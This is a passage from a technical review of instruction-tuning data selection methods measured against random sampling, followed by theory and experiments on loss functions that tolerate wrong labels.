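Candidate examples can also conflict with one another. *SPICE* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores an example higher if its gradient adds a direction that the chosen subset lacks, and lower if its gradient points against the subset's average direction. It penalises conflicting examples instead of excluding them because many carry a lot of information. A rare correct fact, such as Gitega's status as a capital, may conflict with the majority just as an error does. With 10% of the data, SPICE matched or beat six other methods, including training on all the data, over eight benchmarks with LLaMA2-7B and Qwen2-7B.

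Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, estimate influence without gradients by placing the candidate in the prompt as a worked example. For each candidate, they choose a few varied and complex test examples from among its nearest neighbours in meaning. They then measure how far the IFD of these neighbours falls when the candidate precedes them, giving the candidate more credit for helping its more distant neighbours. Finally, a diversity filter removes close duplicates.

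They selected 10% of the GPT-4 pairs and 10% of WizardLM, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on each subset, and had GPT-4.1-mini compare the resulting models with models trained on the full data. The score is 1 + (wins − losses) / comparisons. On the GPT-4 pairs, their method scored 1.22 with Llama and 1.26 with Mistral, compared with 1.20 and 1.25 for plain IFD. On WizardLM, plain IFD scored slightly higher with Llama and slightly lower with Mistral.

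The abstract states that difficulty and influence correlate negatively, but the rank correlations in the paper are positive, at 0.39 and 0.26. Yet on the GPT-4 pairs, the 10% of examples with the highest IFD and the 10% with the highest influence (before weighting) shared only 10.1% of their members, when two random lists would share 10%. The two selections still seem to produce almost equally good models, so neither score can be picking out a small set of uniquely valuable examples.

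### What the scores measure besides correctness

Selecting examples by score partly selects for certain types of task. The most common requests in the 5% of Alpaca with the highest IFD are to write or generate a story, while those in the lowest 5% are to rewrite or edit a sentence. AlpaGasus kept only 85 of 718 programming examples, dropping 88% of them, compared with 82% of all examples. Chen and colleagues attribute the resulting model's weakness in coding to this. Li and colleagues' selection raised LLaMA 7B's AlpacaEval result from 26.5 to 34.7 but lowered its MMLU score from 41.7 to 36.5. Fu and colleagues' selections, however, raised MMLU scores for both of their models.

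Length is harder to separate from quality. Fu and colleagues included a baseline that selects the longest responses. Each subset in the table contains 5% of the GPT-4 pairs, and each figure is an average over the same eight benchmarks. The table shows the version of T-SHIRT that uses three quarters of the tokens.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Full set | 42.2 | 52.5 |
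| Random | 43.0 | 49.7 |
| Longest responses | 46.8 | 56.9 |
| DEITA | 45.6 | 56.0 |
| IFD | 46.9 | 56.8 |
| T-SHIRT | 47.7 | 57.5 |

Selecting examples by length doesn't require a model, yet it does as well as IFD and better than DEITA. One benchmark, GSM8K, accounts for much of the difference in scores between methods. The Qwen model scored 33 on it after training on random data and 87 after training on data selected by T-SHIRT. Without GSM8K, T-SHIRT's average lead over random data with this model falls from about eight points to just over one.

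Scores can also favour short examples, as Cui and colleagues found with DEITA's quality scorer. They corrected for this by dividing the pool into 40 groups by length and giving the groups with longer conversations larger quotas. Using the same quotas for all methods also made the test of quality fairer. Over three training runs each, Qwen3-4B averaged 56.6 after training on random examples, 58.1 on those with the highest quality scores and 58.9 on the full method's selection. The quality score thus measures something useful apart from length, and covering more features improves results slightly further.

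Avoiding redundancy may matter as much as the score. When Han and Huang removed their filter against similar examples, the result for Llama on the GPT-4 pairs fell from 1.22 to 1.16, a larger difference than the one between their score and IFD. Redundancy also helps explain how a small subset can match a large dataset, since near-copies add little. Specialised knowledge is less redundant. Llama-3.1-8B scored 65 on the medical part of MMLU when trained on the 30% of a medical dataset that Han and Huang selected, compared with 71 when trained on the full set.

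How good a subset looks also depends on the tests. Cui and colleagues report separate averages for six tests with known answers and for three that a language model judges:

| Model | Known answers: full set | Known answers: random | Known answers: H-MSAE | Judged: full set | Judged: random | Judged: H-MSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 | 76.4 | 77.4 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 39.0 |
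| Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 75.8 | 80.3 | 33.0 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.4 | 64.6 | 63.0 | 36.7 | 36.1 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 39.2 | 37.1 | 41.9 |

H-MSAE beat the full set on the judged tests with every model. On the tests with known answers, it roughly matched the full set with four models but fell more than seven points short with Llama, where random examples also slightly outscored it. Its advantage over the full set is therefore almost entirely in judges' preferences, which reflect style as well as content. A similar preference may have helped AlpaGasus, since ChatGPT chose the training data and GPT-4, from the same company, judged the result, though the human comparison also favored AlpaGasus. With LESS, the dependence on the test is explicit, because users must supply examples of the target task before selecting any data.

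## Do selection methods beat random sampling?

Most of the evidence for selection methods comes from the researchers who devised them. A developer deciding whether to use one needs to know how it compares with a random baseline, a model trained on a random subset of the same size. Random sampling takes almost no computation, and a large random sample contains each kind of task in about the same proportion as the pool. Several groups have therefore rerun published methods and compared them with random sampling, often using much larger pools than the original experiments did.

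### Early challenges

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six methods that don't need a stronger model. Two were IFD and LESS, and a third takes the examples with the highest loss. SelectIT has the model rate each example from 1 to 5 and lowers the rating when the model is unsure. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds the examples least similar to those it already has. ZIP looks for a subset that file compression shrinks as little as possible, since such a subset contains little repetition.

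With each method they chose 10,000 examples from OpenHermes 2.5 and another 10,000 from WildChat. OpenHermes 2.5 contains about a million examples from 16 sources, and WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, about 440,000 of them in English. They also drew five random samples from each pool for comparison. The table gives average scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

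| Training data | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (lowest to highest of five) | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| Highest loss | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| IFD | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
| LESS | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| SelectIT | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| DiverseEvol | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
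| ZIP | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Full pool | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Of the 24 results for selected data, five are above the best random run, nine are within the range of the random runs and ten are below the worst. A method exactly as good as random sampling would beat all five random runs one time in six, or about four times in 24, so five is roughly what chance would produce. Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test, and no method had a p-value below 0.30 (the usual threshold is 0.05). But the test was weak because it pooled scores from different benchmarks, and scores vary far more between benchmarks than between methods.

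The method seems to fail partly because the examples it selects lack variety. When the researchers sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and then took the highest-loss examples from each cluster, the average rose from 47.6 to 52.5 with Llama-3 and from 54.0 to 57.2 with Qwen2. This raised the method only to the level of random sampling.

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools of 15,000 to 196,000 examples. The selection methods they tested included AlpaGasus and DEITA, which rely on a stronger model's ratings. They trained LLaMA 7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, in more than 60 configurations. On AlpacaEval with length correction, only DEITA consistently beat random sampling.

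A method's success at one dataset size did not predict its success at another. On Dolly, a set of 15,000 pairs written by Databricks employees, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. The ranking also depended on the test. With 10,000 examples, the methods that did well on AlpacaEval tended to do slightly worse on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses meet explicit requirements.

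One of their controls supports selection. They removed every example that any of the methods had chosen and drew further random samples from the rest. Models trained on these samples did worse than the others in most evaluations, so the scores carry some information about which examples are useful. But an ordinary random sample includes some of those examples anyway, and that often seems to be enough.

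### Choosing hundreds of thousands of examples

Developers of widely used models train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, far more than 10,000. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested selection at that scale in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, choosing up to 2.5 million examples from a pool of 5.8 million. The pool combines the full versions of the datasets used to build the 326,000-example training mixture for TÜLU 2, an openly documented model. Two collections, FLAN and Open Orca, make up 94% of the pool.

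In the main comparison, each method chose 326,000 examples to train Llama 2 7B. The plain random baseline drew from the whole pool, and the balanced random baseline drew equally from every source dataset until the smaller ones ran out. The table shows four of the seven tests. SQuAD tests question answering on a passage and scores each answer by the words it shares with the reference answer.

| Training data | MMLU | GSM8K | SQuAD | AlpacaEval | Average of all seven |
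|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random | 52.2 | 18.0 | 81.5 | 33.9 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 51.5 | 21.8 | 87.9 | 43.2 | 47.5 |
| Highest loss | 49.1 | 10.5 | 80.3 | 5.6 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 45.7 | 21.8 | 17.0 | 57.4 | 35.7 |
| TÜLU 2 mixture | 50.0 | 22.7 | 86.9 | 54.4 | 49.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.2 | 35.2 | 89.0 | 45.6 | 50.9 |

IFD scores almost 12 points below balanced random sampling, but the gap is only about two points without SQuAD. IFD favoured ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. A model that has learned to answer in full, chatty sentences gives answers that share fewer words with SQuAD's short reference answers, even when they are right. The same conversations probably explain why IFD has the highest AlpacaEval score in the table.

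RDS+, Ivison and colleagues' own method, has the highest average. Leaving GSM8K out of the average halves its lead over balanced random sampling, from 3.4 points to 1.7, and puts the human-curated mixture slightly ahead of it. The random sampling figures are averages of three runs, while every other row is a single run, so differences of a point or so mean little.

Ivison and colleagues also used each method to choose 10,000 examples for one task at a time, from either the full pool or a random 200,000 of it. With the larger pool, the average score fell from 38.7 to 35.8 for IFD and from 34.2 to 30.4 for the highest-loss method, but rose from 46.4 to 50.5 for RDS+. The first two probably got worse because 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but only the top 0.2% of the large one. Any score measures usefulness imperfectly, and the extreme top of a ranking collects examples that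 score highly for other reasons, such as garbled text, which has a very high loss. RDS+ selects examples for their resemblance to the target task, and a larger pool contains closer matches.

For the successor model, TÜLU 3, the researchers used each method to choose 939,000 examples, as many as in the official mixture, from a pool of 4.8 million, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. RDS+ averaged 76.1, balanced random sampling 74.7 and plain random sampling 74.6, all above the official mixture's 73.3.

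The curators' work still had some value, since they chose the datasets that the random examples came from. They also had aims that the seven tests do not cover, such as safety and when to refuse a request, which account for about 12% of the official mixture. RDS+ also had the advantage of using sample questions from the tests to choose its data.

### How RDS+ works

The name stands for representation-based data selection. The user supplies some examples of the target task, called queries. Ivison and colleagues used between 8 (for GSM8K) and 500 (for SQuAD). The method then searches the pool for examples that a language model represents similarly to the queries.

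When a model reads a text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, known as a hidden state. RDS+ takes the hidden states from the last layer and averages them into one list for the whole example, instruction and response together. In an example of $L$ tokens, token $i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{i}{1 + 2 + \dots + L}.$$

With three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Later tokens get more weight because a token's hidden state reflects only the text up to that token, so the first hidden state contains almost nothing about the example. The similarity of two examples is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction.

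The method then goes through the queries in rounds, picking for each query the most similar example not yet picked for that query, until the subset is full. With several target tasks, an example's score for a task is its similarity to the closest query from that task, and the method goes through the tasks in rounds instead. Averaging the scores across tasks lowered the result from 50.9 to 47.9. Similarities to GSM8K queries tend to be higher than similarities to AlpacaEval queries, so averaging causes mathematics problems to displace other examples.

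Whether the method works can depend on the choice of queries. Ivison and colleagues replaced the sample test questions with prompts from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. RDS+ still averaged 50.4 on the TÜLU 2 pool, but its average on the TÜLU 3 pool fell to 67.3, more than seven points below random sampling, with especially large losses on questions about passages. Similarity also doesn't guarantee correctness. A wrong solution to a school mathematics problem looks much like a right one, and nothing in the method separates them.

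### The cost of selection

A method that reads every example in the pool can easily use more computation than it saves. Ivison and colleagues estimate that reading a token costs about a third as much as training on it. By their formula, scoring a pool of $P$ examples with RDS+ and then training on $D$ of them costs as much as training on

$$D + \frac{P}{3}$$

random examples. For the pool of 5.8 million, the second term is about 1.9 million. Someone who selects 10,000 examples could have trained on nearly two million random ones for the same price, and someone who selects 326,000 could have trained on about 2.3 million.

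Scoring takes the same amount of computation however many examples are selected, so it matters less as the subset grows. In the experiments, RDS+ beat random sampling by about two points on average while using less computation once the subset reached around 326,000 examples. With more than a million, it also beat training on the entire pool. A smaller model can do the scoring with less computation. In a separate test with a pool of 100,000 examples, scoring with a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave an average of 61.9 across eight trained models, compared with 63.0 when Llama 2 7B did the scoring.

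Selection methods are harder to justify for small datasets. Diddee and Ippolito estimated what each method would cost, in dollars, for a user who rents eight GPUs at about $8 an hour or, for AlpaGasus, pays for access to a commercial model.

| Dataset | Examples | AlpaGasus | DEITA | IFD | Training on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 15,000 | 4 | 10 | 32 | 5 |
| Alpaca | 52,000 | 13 | 34 | 111 | 16 |
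| FLAN (reduced) | 88,000 | 21 | 57 | 188 | 29 |
| Evol-Instruct | 196,000 | 50 | 130 | 427 | 216 |

IFD took two to seven times as much computation as training on the full dataset, and DEITA took less than full training only for the largest dataset. These amounts depend heavily on the software. Fu and colleagues, using a method derived from IFD, selected from 52,000 examples in 40 minutes on a single GPU, whereas the Alpaca figure for IFD is based on more than 14 hours on eight. A developer can also reuse the scores for many models. But some methods take too much computation to be practical. Xia and colleagues gave up on one that would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs. For datasets of this size, saving computation is a poor reason to select data, so the selected data would have to produce a better model to justify selection.

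### Selecting for a single task

Selection is most likely to beat random sampling when the developer knows what the model will be used for. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues compared methods that use sample questions from the target task in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They chose between 500 and 10,000 examples from a TÜLU 2 pool of about 198,000 and trained Llama 2 7B three times in each condition.

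With the selection procedure held fixed, LESS did best on three of five tasks: BBH, multilingual question answering and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. RDS+ did best on GSM8K, which accounted for half its lead over random sampling in Ivison and colleagues' experiment. On programming, random samples were competitive at the larger sizes. The targeted methods helped most clearly with small subsets, and random sampling tended to catch up as the number of examples grew.

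The advantage over random sampling must narrow somewhat as the subset grows, because the closest matches are chosen first, later additions resemble the target less, and a subset as large as the pool contains the same examples under either method. Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how much the best possible subset can gain over a random one. The leading term of this limit is proportional to $B^{-1/d}$, where $B$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions in which the method compares them. LESS uses 8,192 dimensions, and with that many the term shrinks by less than 0.1% between 500 and 10,000 examples. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. The theorem therefore adds little to the experimental evidence that the gains shrink.

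Another experiment tested whether examples more similar to the target are more useful for training. The researchers ranked the pool by similarity to the queries, divided it into ten groups and trained on 500 examples from each. With LESS, the model's loss on the queries rose steadily from the closest group to the farthest. With RDS+, the relation was weak and inconsistent. A lower loss did not reliably lead to more correct answers, however. Among the closest groups, training on data chosen by a general-purpose text-similarity model produced more correct answers than training on LESS's data on four of the five tasks, even though the loss on the queries was much higher.

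The ranking of methods also changed with the pool. When Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments with 200,000 examples from Dolci Instruct, a more recent collection, RDS+ often matched or beat LESS on BBH, programming and GSM8K. Random sampling was again competitive at larger sizes. One newer model, Qwen3 4B, did better on MMLU-Pro with no instruction tuning than after tuning on any of the selected subsets.

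### Picking the longest responses

A selection method can beat random sampling and still be needlessly complicated if a simpler rule does as well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers to 1,030 instructions with those of models trained on other data.

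| Compared with | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 examples | 46.3 | 25.4 | 28.3 |
| The 1,000 Alpaca examples rated highest by ChatGPT | 67.7 | 16.5 | 15.8 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 72.4 | 12.4 | 15.2 |

A second judge, Google's PaLM-2, gave similar results. ChatGPT had rated most of the long examples 3.5 out of 5, below AlpaGasus's minimum of 4.5, so selecting by rating and selecting by length yield largely different data.

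Judges favor long answers, which complicates the last two comparisons because the models trained on other Alpaca data wrote answers less than half as long. The comparison with LIMA is fairer because both models wrote answers of similar length, about 225 and 212 tokens on average. The model trained on long Alpaca responses still won. With Llama-2-13B as the base model, however, the model trained on LIMA's examples won 44% of the comparisons and the one trained on long responses won 36%.

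Selecting the longest examples has had mixed results against random sampling. Xia and colleagues chose the longest examples within each cluster, to preserve variety. Trained on these examples, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.2 with OpenHermes and 55.5 with WildChat, above every random run and every other selection method they tried. But both of Qwen2-7B's scores fell within the range of the random runs. In Diddee and Ippolito's experiments, which corrected AlpacaEval for length, picking the longest responses did not consistently beat random sampling.

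The length of the response relative to the instruction may matter more than total length. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) compared four simple measures: an example's total length, the ratio of response tokens to prompt tokens, the rarity of the words in the response, and the similarity in meaning between prompt and response. For each measure, they split the data into low, middle and high thirds with equal numbers of tokens and trained a separate model on each third. They used Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN.

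The share of the example taken up by the response was the most consistent predictor of how well the model could predict new responses. Similarity in meaning had also looked promising on Natural Instructions, but nearly half of the examples with the highest response share were in the top third by similarity. On FLAN, about half of the examples with the highest response share were in the middle third, which did best there. When Necula and colleagues removed these examples from the FLAN data, the middle third lost its lead. Removing the examples with the highest similarity barely changed the results for response share.

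Response length explains much of this. The model learns mainly from response tokens, and the typical example in the top third of Natural Instructions has a nine-token response, compared with one token elsewhere. With total tokens held equal, the top third therefore contains far more response tokens to learn from. The finding is useful for anyone with a fixed token budget, but it concerns the amount of training signal, not whether responses are right. The study also ran each condition only once, used a tenth of each dataset and had no random baseline. An AI judge's scores for the models' answers overlapped heavily between the thirds.

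### Why developers' own tests look better

New methods continue to beat random sampling when their developers test them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, have the model answer each instruction five times and prefer instructions whose answers differ most. They chose 10,000 examples from pools of 52,000 to 100,000 and averaged the results of five runs. Their method beat random sampling by 2.3 to 6.5 points in all six combinations of model and pool. IFD, which did badly in the large-scale tests, beat random sampling in five of the six.

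Pool size explains part of the contrast. Choosing 10,000 examples from 52,000 keeps almost a fifth, so a flawed score can't easily fill the subset with odd examples, and a pool from a single source has less variety to lose. But size can't explain all of the contrast, since Diddee and Ippolito found inconsistent gains with small pools too.

Developers also tune their own methods more than their competitors'. The answer-divergence method sorts instructions into clusters before choosing from each. In a test with LLaMA3-8B on the smallest pool, it averaged 50.9 with the chosen setting of 1,000 clusters, 46.2 with 500 and 45.9 with 2,000, while random sampling scored 46.1. Nearly all of the advantage in this test therefore depended on the number of clusters. The same setting did well on the other pools, which counts in its favour, but Li, Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods with their recommended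 settings, and someone using the new method on different data would not know the best number in advance.

The number of random runs matters because random samples differ in quality by chance. In Xia and colleagues' experiments with Llama-3 and OpenHermes, the best random sample beat the worst by 2.4 points. If a method beats a single random sample by two points, the reason may be that the sample was a poor one.

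Whether a selection method beats random sampling can depend on the test. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison at 326,000 examples, IFD beat balanced random sampling by 14 points on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, but scored lower on average across the seven tests. Many of the original papers on selection methods relied mainly on such judges, while the independent evaluations gave more weight to questions with known answers.

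Finally, targeted methods need examples of the task they are selecting data for. Xia and colleagues had no particular task in mind, so they gave LESS 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target, and it did worse than every random run in three of four cases. Nayak and colleagues gave it real sample questions, and it often beat random sampling. These results are consistent because LESS selects data that resembles its target examples, and a random sample already resembles a random part of the pool.

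### Where selection still helps

The evidence for selection is strongest when a model is being prepared for a known task, particularly with few training examples. RDS+ raised the GSM8K score from 21.8 to 35.2 even though it was also selecting data for six other tests. For a general assistant, whose future tasks are unknown, the advantage over random sampling is small and unreliable, and the developer is unlikely to know beforehand which method will help.

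Selecting for variety has better support than most scores of individual quality, and sampling can add some variety without scoring any examples. Drawing equally from each source dataset raised the average of a random sample from 44.5 to 47.5 on the TÜLU 2 pool, though it made no difference on the TÜLU 3 pool. Human judgement about sources also worked fairly well. The curators of the TÜLU 2 mixture gave a third of the space to ShareGPT conversations, which make up less than 2% of the pool. Their mixture beat balanced random sampling by two points, mostly because of its AlpacaEval results.

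These experiments don't show that errors in the data are harmless. The selection methods hardly measure correctness, and random sampling did well on pools that developers had assembled from datasets they already considered good. If a tenth of the responses in a pool are wrong, about a tenth of a random sample will be wrong, and the training loss will include those wrong responses.

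## Which losses tolerate wrong labels in theory?

Developers can rarely remove every wrong response from a training set, so it matters whether the remaining ones must change what the model learns. Researchers first studied this for classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that under certain losses, random wrong labels do not change which model is best. Language models also choose each token from a fixed list, the vocabulary, so the result might also apply to them.

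### The noise-tolerance theorem

Suppose there are $K$ possible labels, and let $L(i)$ be a model's loss on an example if the example's label is $i$. The model's risk $R$ is its average loss on correctly labelled data. Now suppose that random errors replace a share $\eta$ of the labels, and that each of the $K-1$ wrong labels is equally likely as the replacement. For an example whose correct label is $y$, the expected loss becomes

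$$(1-\eta)\,L(y) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq y} L(i).$$

The theorem applies to losses for which the sum over all $K$ labels is a constant $C$, whatever the model predicts. The sum over the wrong labels is then $C - L(y)$. Substituting this and averaging over all examples gives the noisy risk:

$$R_\eta = \left(1 - \frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right) R + \frac{\eta\, C}{K-1}.$$

The last term is the same for every model, so if the factor in front of $R$ is positive, the model with the lowest risk on clean data also has the lowest risk on noisy data. The factor is positive when $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two labels and 90% for ten. At 90% noise with ten labels, the correct label is no more common than any wrong one, so the labels contain no information.

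The loss $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the label in the data, meets the condition. The probabilities of the $K$ possible labels add up to 1, so their losses add up to $K-1$. Papers on classifiers usually call this loss mean absolute error and define it as $2(1-p)$. Language-model experiments often use $-p$, which differs from $1-p$ only by a constant.

Cross-entropy fails the condition because the sum of its losses over all labels varies with the model's predictions. With two labels, the sum is 1.39 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5 and 4.62 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, and it has no upper limit. The extra term in the noisy risk therefore depends on the model. It is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so random errors pull the model away from confident predictions.

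A model trained with cross-entropy can still give the correct label the highest probability. Training moves the model's predicted probabilities toward the label frequencies in the data, and under uniform noise below the threshold the correct label is still the most frequent. But a language model that samples its output would then give wrong answers about as often as they appear in the data.

Ghosh and colleagues tested both losses with 60% random labels. On images of handwritten digits, cross-entropy reached an accuracy of 58.9% and $1-p$ reached 98.0%. On news articles with 46 topics, cross-entropy reached 46.7% and $1-p$ reached 63.6%, down from 80.8% with clean labels. The theorem compares models by their risk over unlimited data, and training on 9,000 articles may not find the model with the lowest risk. Noise also shrinks the differences in risk between models. With ten labels and 60%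 noise, the factor in front of $R$ is one third, and the researchers' bound on the extra errors due to a finite sample triples.

Two further theorems cover less evenly spread errors. The first allows for error rates that vary between examples, and the second for labels that each have their own typical mistakes, such as cats labelled as dogs. Both guarantee that the wrong labels don't change which model is best, but only if that model has zero risk on clean data, which for $1-p$ means giving every correct label a probability of 1. The second theorem also requires the correct label to be more common than any single wrong one.

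### Generalised cross-entropy

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed a family of losses between the two:

$$L_\alpha = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is $1-p$, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches $-\log p$. The loss can never exceed $1/\alpha$. Its rate of change with $p$ is $-p^{\alpha-1}$, and $p$ changes with the target's score at the rate $p(1-p)$, so the upward push on the score is

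$$p^\alpha(1-p).$$

This is the cross-entropy push multiplied by a token weight of $p^\alpha$. Wang and colleagues describe the weight as a gate that controls how much training relies on the model's current prediction. At $\alpha = 1$ the weight is $p$, as in the simple prior-leaning loss described earlier and in Dynamic Fine-Tuning, a method for language models.

| $\alpha$ | Push at $p = 0.01$ | Push at $p = 0.5$ | Push at $p = 0.9$ |
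|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.099 | 0.35 | 0.095 |
| 0.7 | 0.039 | 0.31 | 0.093 |
| 1 (the loss $1-p$) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.090 |

For values of $\alpha$ below 1, the theorem holds only approximately. Zhang and Sabuncu prove that under uniform noise, the clean risk of the model that is best on the noisy data exceeds the lowest possible clean risk by at most

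$$\frac{\eta\,(K^{1-\alpha}-1)}{\alpha\,(K-1-\eta K)}.$$

With ten labels and 40% noise, this is zero at $\alpha = 1$ and about 0.11 at $\alpha = 0.7$, where the largest possible loss on an example is 1.43.

### Why the tolerant losses learn slowly

A correct label that the model has not yet learned also has a low probability, so its gradient is also small. Lin and Ie (2026), in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?*, calculate the effect on training time. If training takes very small steps on a single example, $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^{1+\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 0 for cross-entropy and 1 for $1-p$, provided that the remaining factor in the gradient stays roughly constant. Raising $p$ from a starting value $p_0$ to 0.5 then takes $\log(0.5/p_0)$ units of time with cross-entropy and $1/p_0 - 2$ with $1-p$. From a start of 0.01, these are 3.9 and 98 units. From 0.0001,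 they are 8.5 and 9,998. Lin and Ie find that the time needed to fit a wrong label depends on the starting probability in the same way, so $1-p$ slows the learning of unfamiliar correct labels as much as the learning of wrong ones.

Image classifiers show how severe the slowdown can be. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network with clean labels. It reached 39.92% accuracy after seven epochs with cross-entropy, but only 38.29% after 2,000 epochs with $1-p$. The number of categories matters because an untrained network gives each of $K$ categories a probability of around $1/K$. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2023), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, found that none of the losses that resisted noise with ten categories enabled a network to learn a dataset with 1,000. To address this, they add a constant to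 the given label's score during training. For $1-p$, the constant is large enough to raise the label's average starting probability to 0.15.

A pretrained language model starts from a better position if it already gives most correct tokens a sizeable probability. Lin and Ie tested a case without this advantage by training a 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 model to answer questions about financial reports, without telling it what to do or how to format its answers. The model wrote its own reasoning before each answer, and they applied the loss to the probability of the whole answer given that reasoning. For every question in the first batch, they estimated this probability at no more than one in a hundred million. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or higher, accuracy stayed at zero. It reached 21.9% with cross-entropy and 30.5% with $\alpha = 0.25$.

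Replacing 20% of the answers with answers to other questions lowered accuracy to 15.6% with cross-entropy but only to 29.6% with $\alpha = 0.25$. A mild change to the loss thus protected considerably against random errors without preventing the model from learning, though most of these figures come from single runs.

Zhang and Sabuncu compared uniform noise with class-dependent noise on photographs. In class-dependent noise, each affected category has one particular wrong label. In CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, these errors included cats labelled as dogs and trucks labelled as cars. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

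| Dataset | Noise | Cross-entropy | $1-p$ | Generalised, $\alpha = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% uniform | 81.9 | 67.0 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% class-dependent | 80.1 | 45.5 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% uniform | 48.2 | 9.0 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% class-dependent | 42.7 | 8.2 | 47.2 |

The loss with the strongest guarantee has the worst results in every row, because the network hardly learns with it. The intermediate loss does well under uniform noise, but class-dependent noise shrinks its advantage on CIFAR-100 and reverses it on CIFAR-10. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the network becomes confident in wrong labels when they come from categories similar to the correct ones.

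The best $\alpha$ depends on how noisy the data are, which a developer may not know. *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test with three categories in which a program learned $\alpha$. The learned value was 0.67 with clean labels, 0.83 with 20% noise and 0.92 with 40% noise. Accuracy was 8.1 points higher than with cross-entropy at 20% noise and 11.6 points higher at 40%. But the program chose $\alpha$ by measuring accuracy on a separate set of clean examples, so the method still needed some curated data.

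### Losses that model the errors

A loss can include a description of how the errors arise instead of discounting all unlikely labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) uses a table of the probabilities that each label turns into each other label. In Zhang and Sabuncu's tests on CIFAR-100 with 40% class-dependent noise, a loss corrected with the true table reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 42.7% for plain cross-entropy. With a table estimated from the noisy data, it reached only 34.4%. Knowing the true error probabilities can therefore help a lot, but the noisy labels alone may not be enough to estimate them accurately.

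Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use a simpler description that requires only knowing which annotator supplied each label. Annotator $i$ has a reliability $\beta_i$ between 0 and 1. The method models each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess among the $K$ options:

$$P(\text{label } y \mid x, i) = \beta_i\, p(y \mid x) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K}.$$

The loss is minus the logarithm of this mixture. Differentiating it gives the usual push of $1-p$, multiplied by the weight

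$$w = \frac{\beta_i\, p}{\beta_i\, p + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

The weight is the probability, under the mixture, that the label did not come from a guess. For a question with four options, it takes these values:

| Model's probability for the label | Weight if $\beta = 0.9$ | Weight if $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

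A label with a probability of 0.1 gets about 18 times as much weight when it comes from the reliable annotator as when it comes from the other one. With $p^\alpha$, the weight would be the same for both. REALM can therefore learn an unexpected fact from a reliable annotator while giving little weight to an equally unexpected label from a less reliable one.

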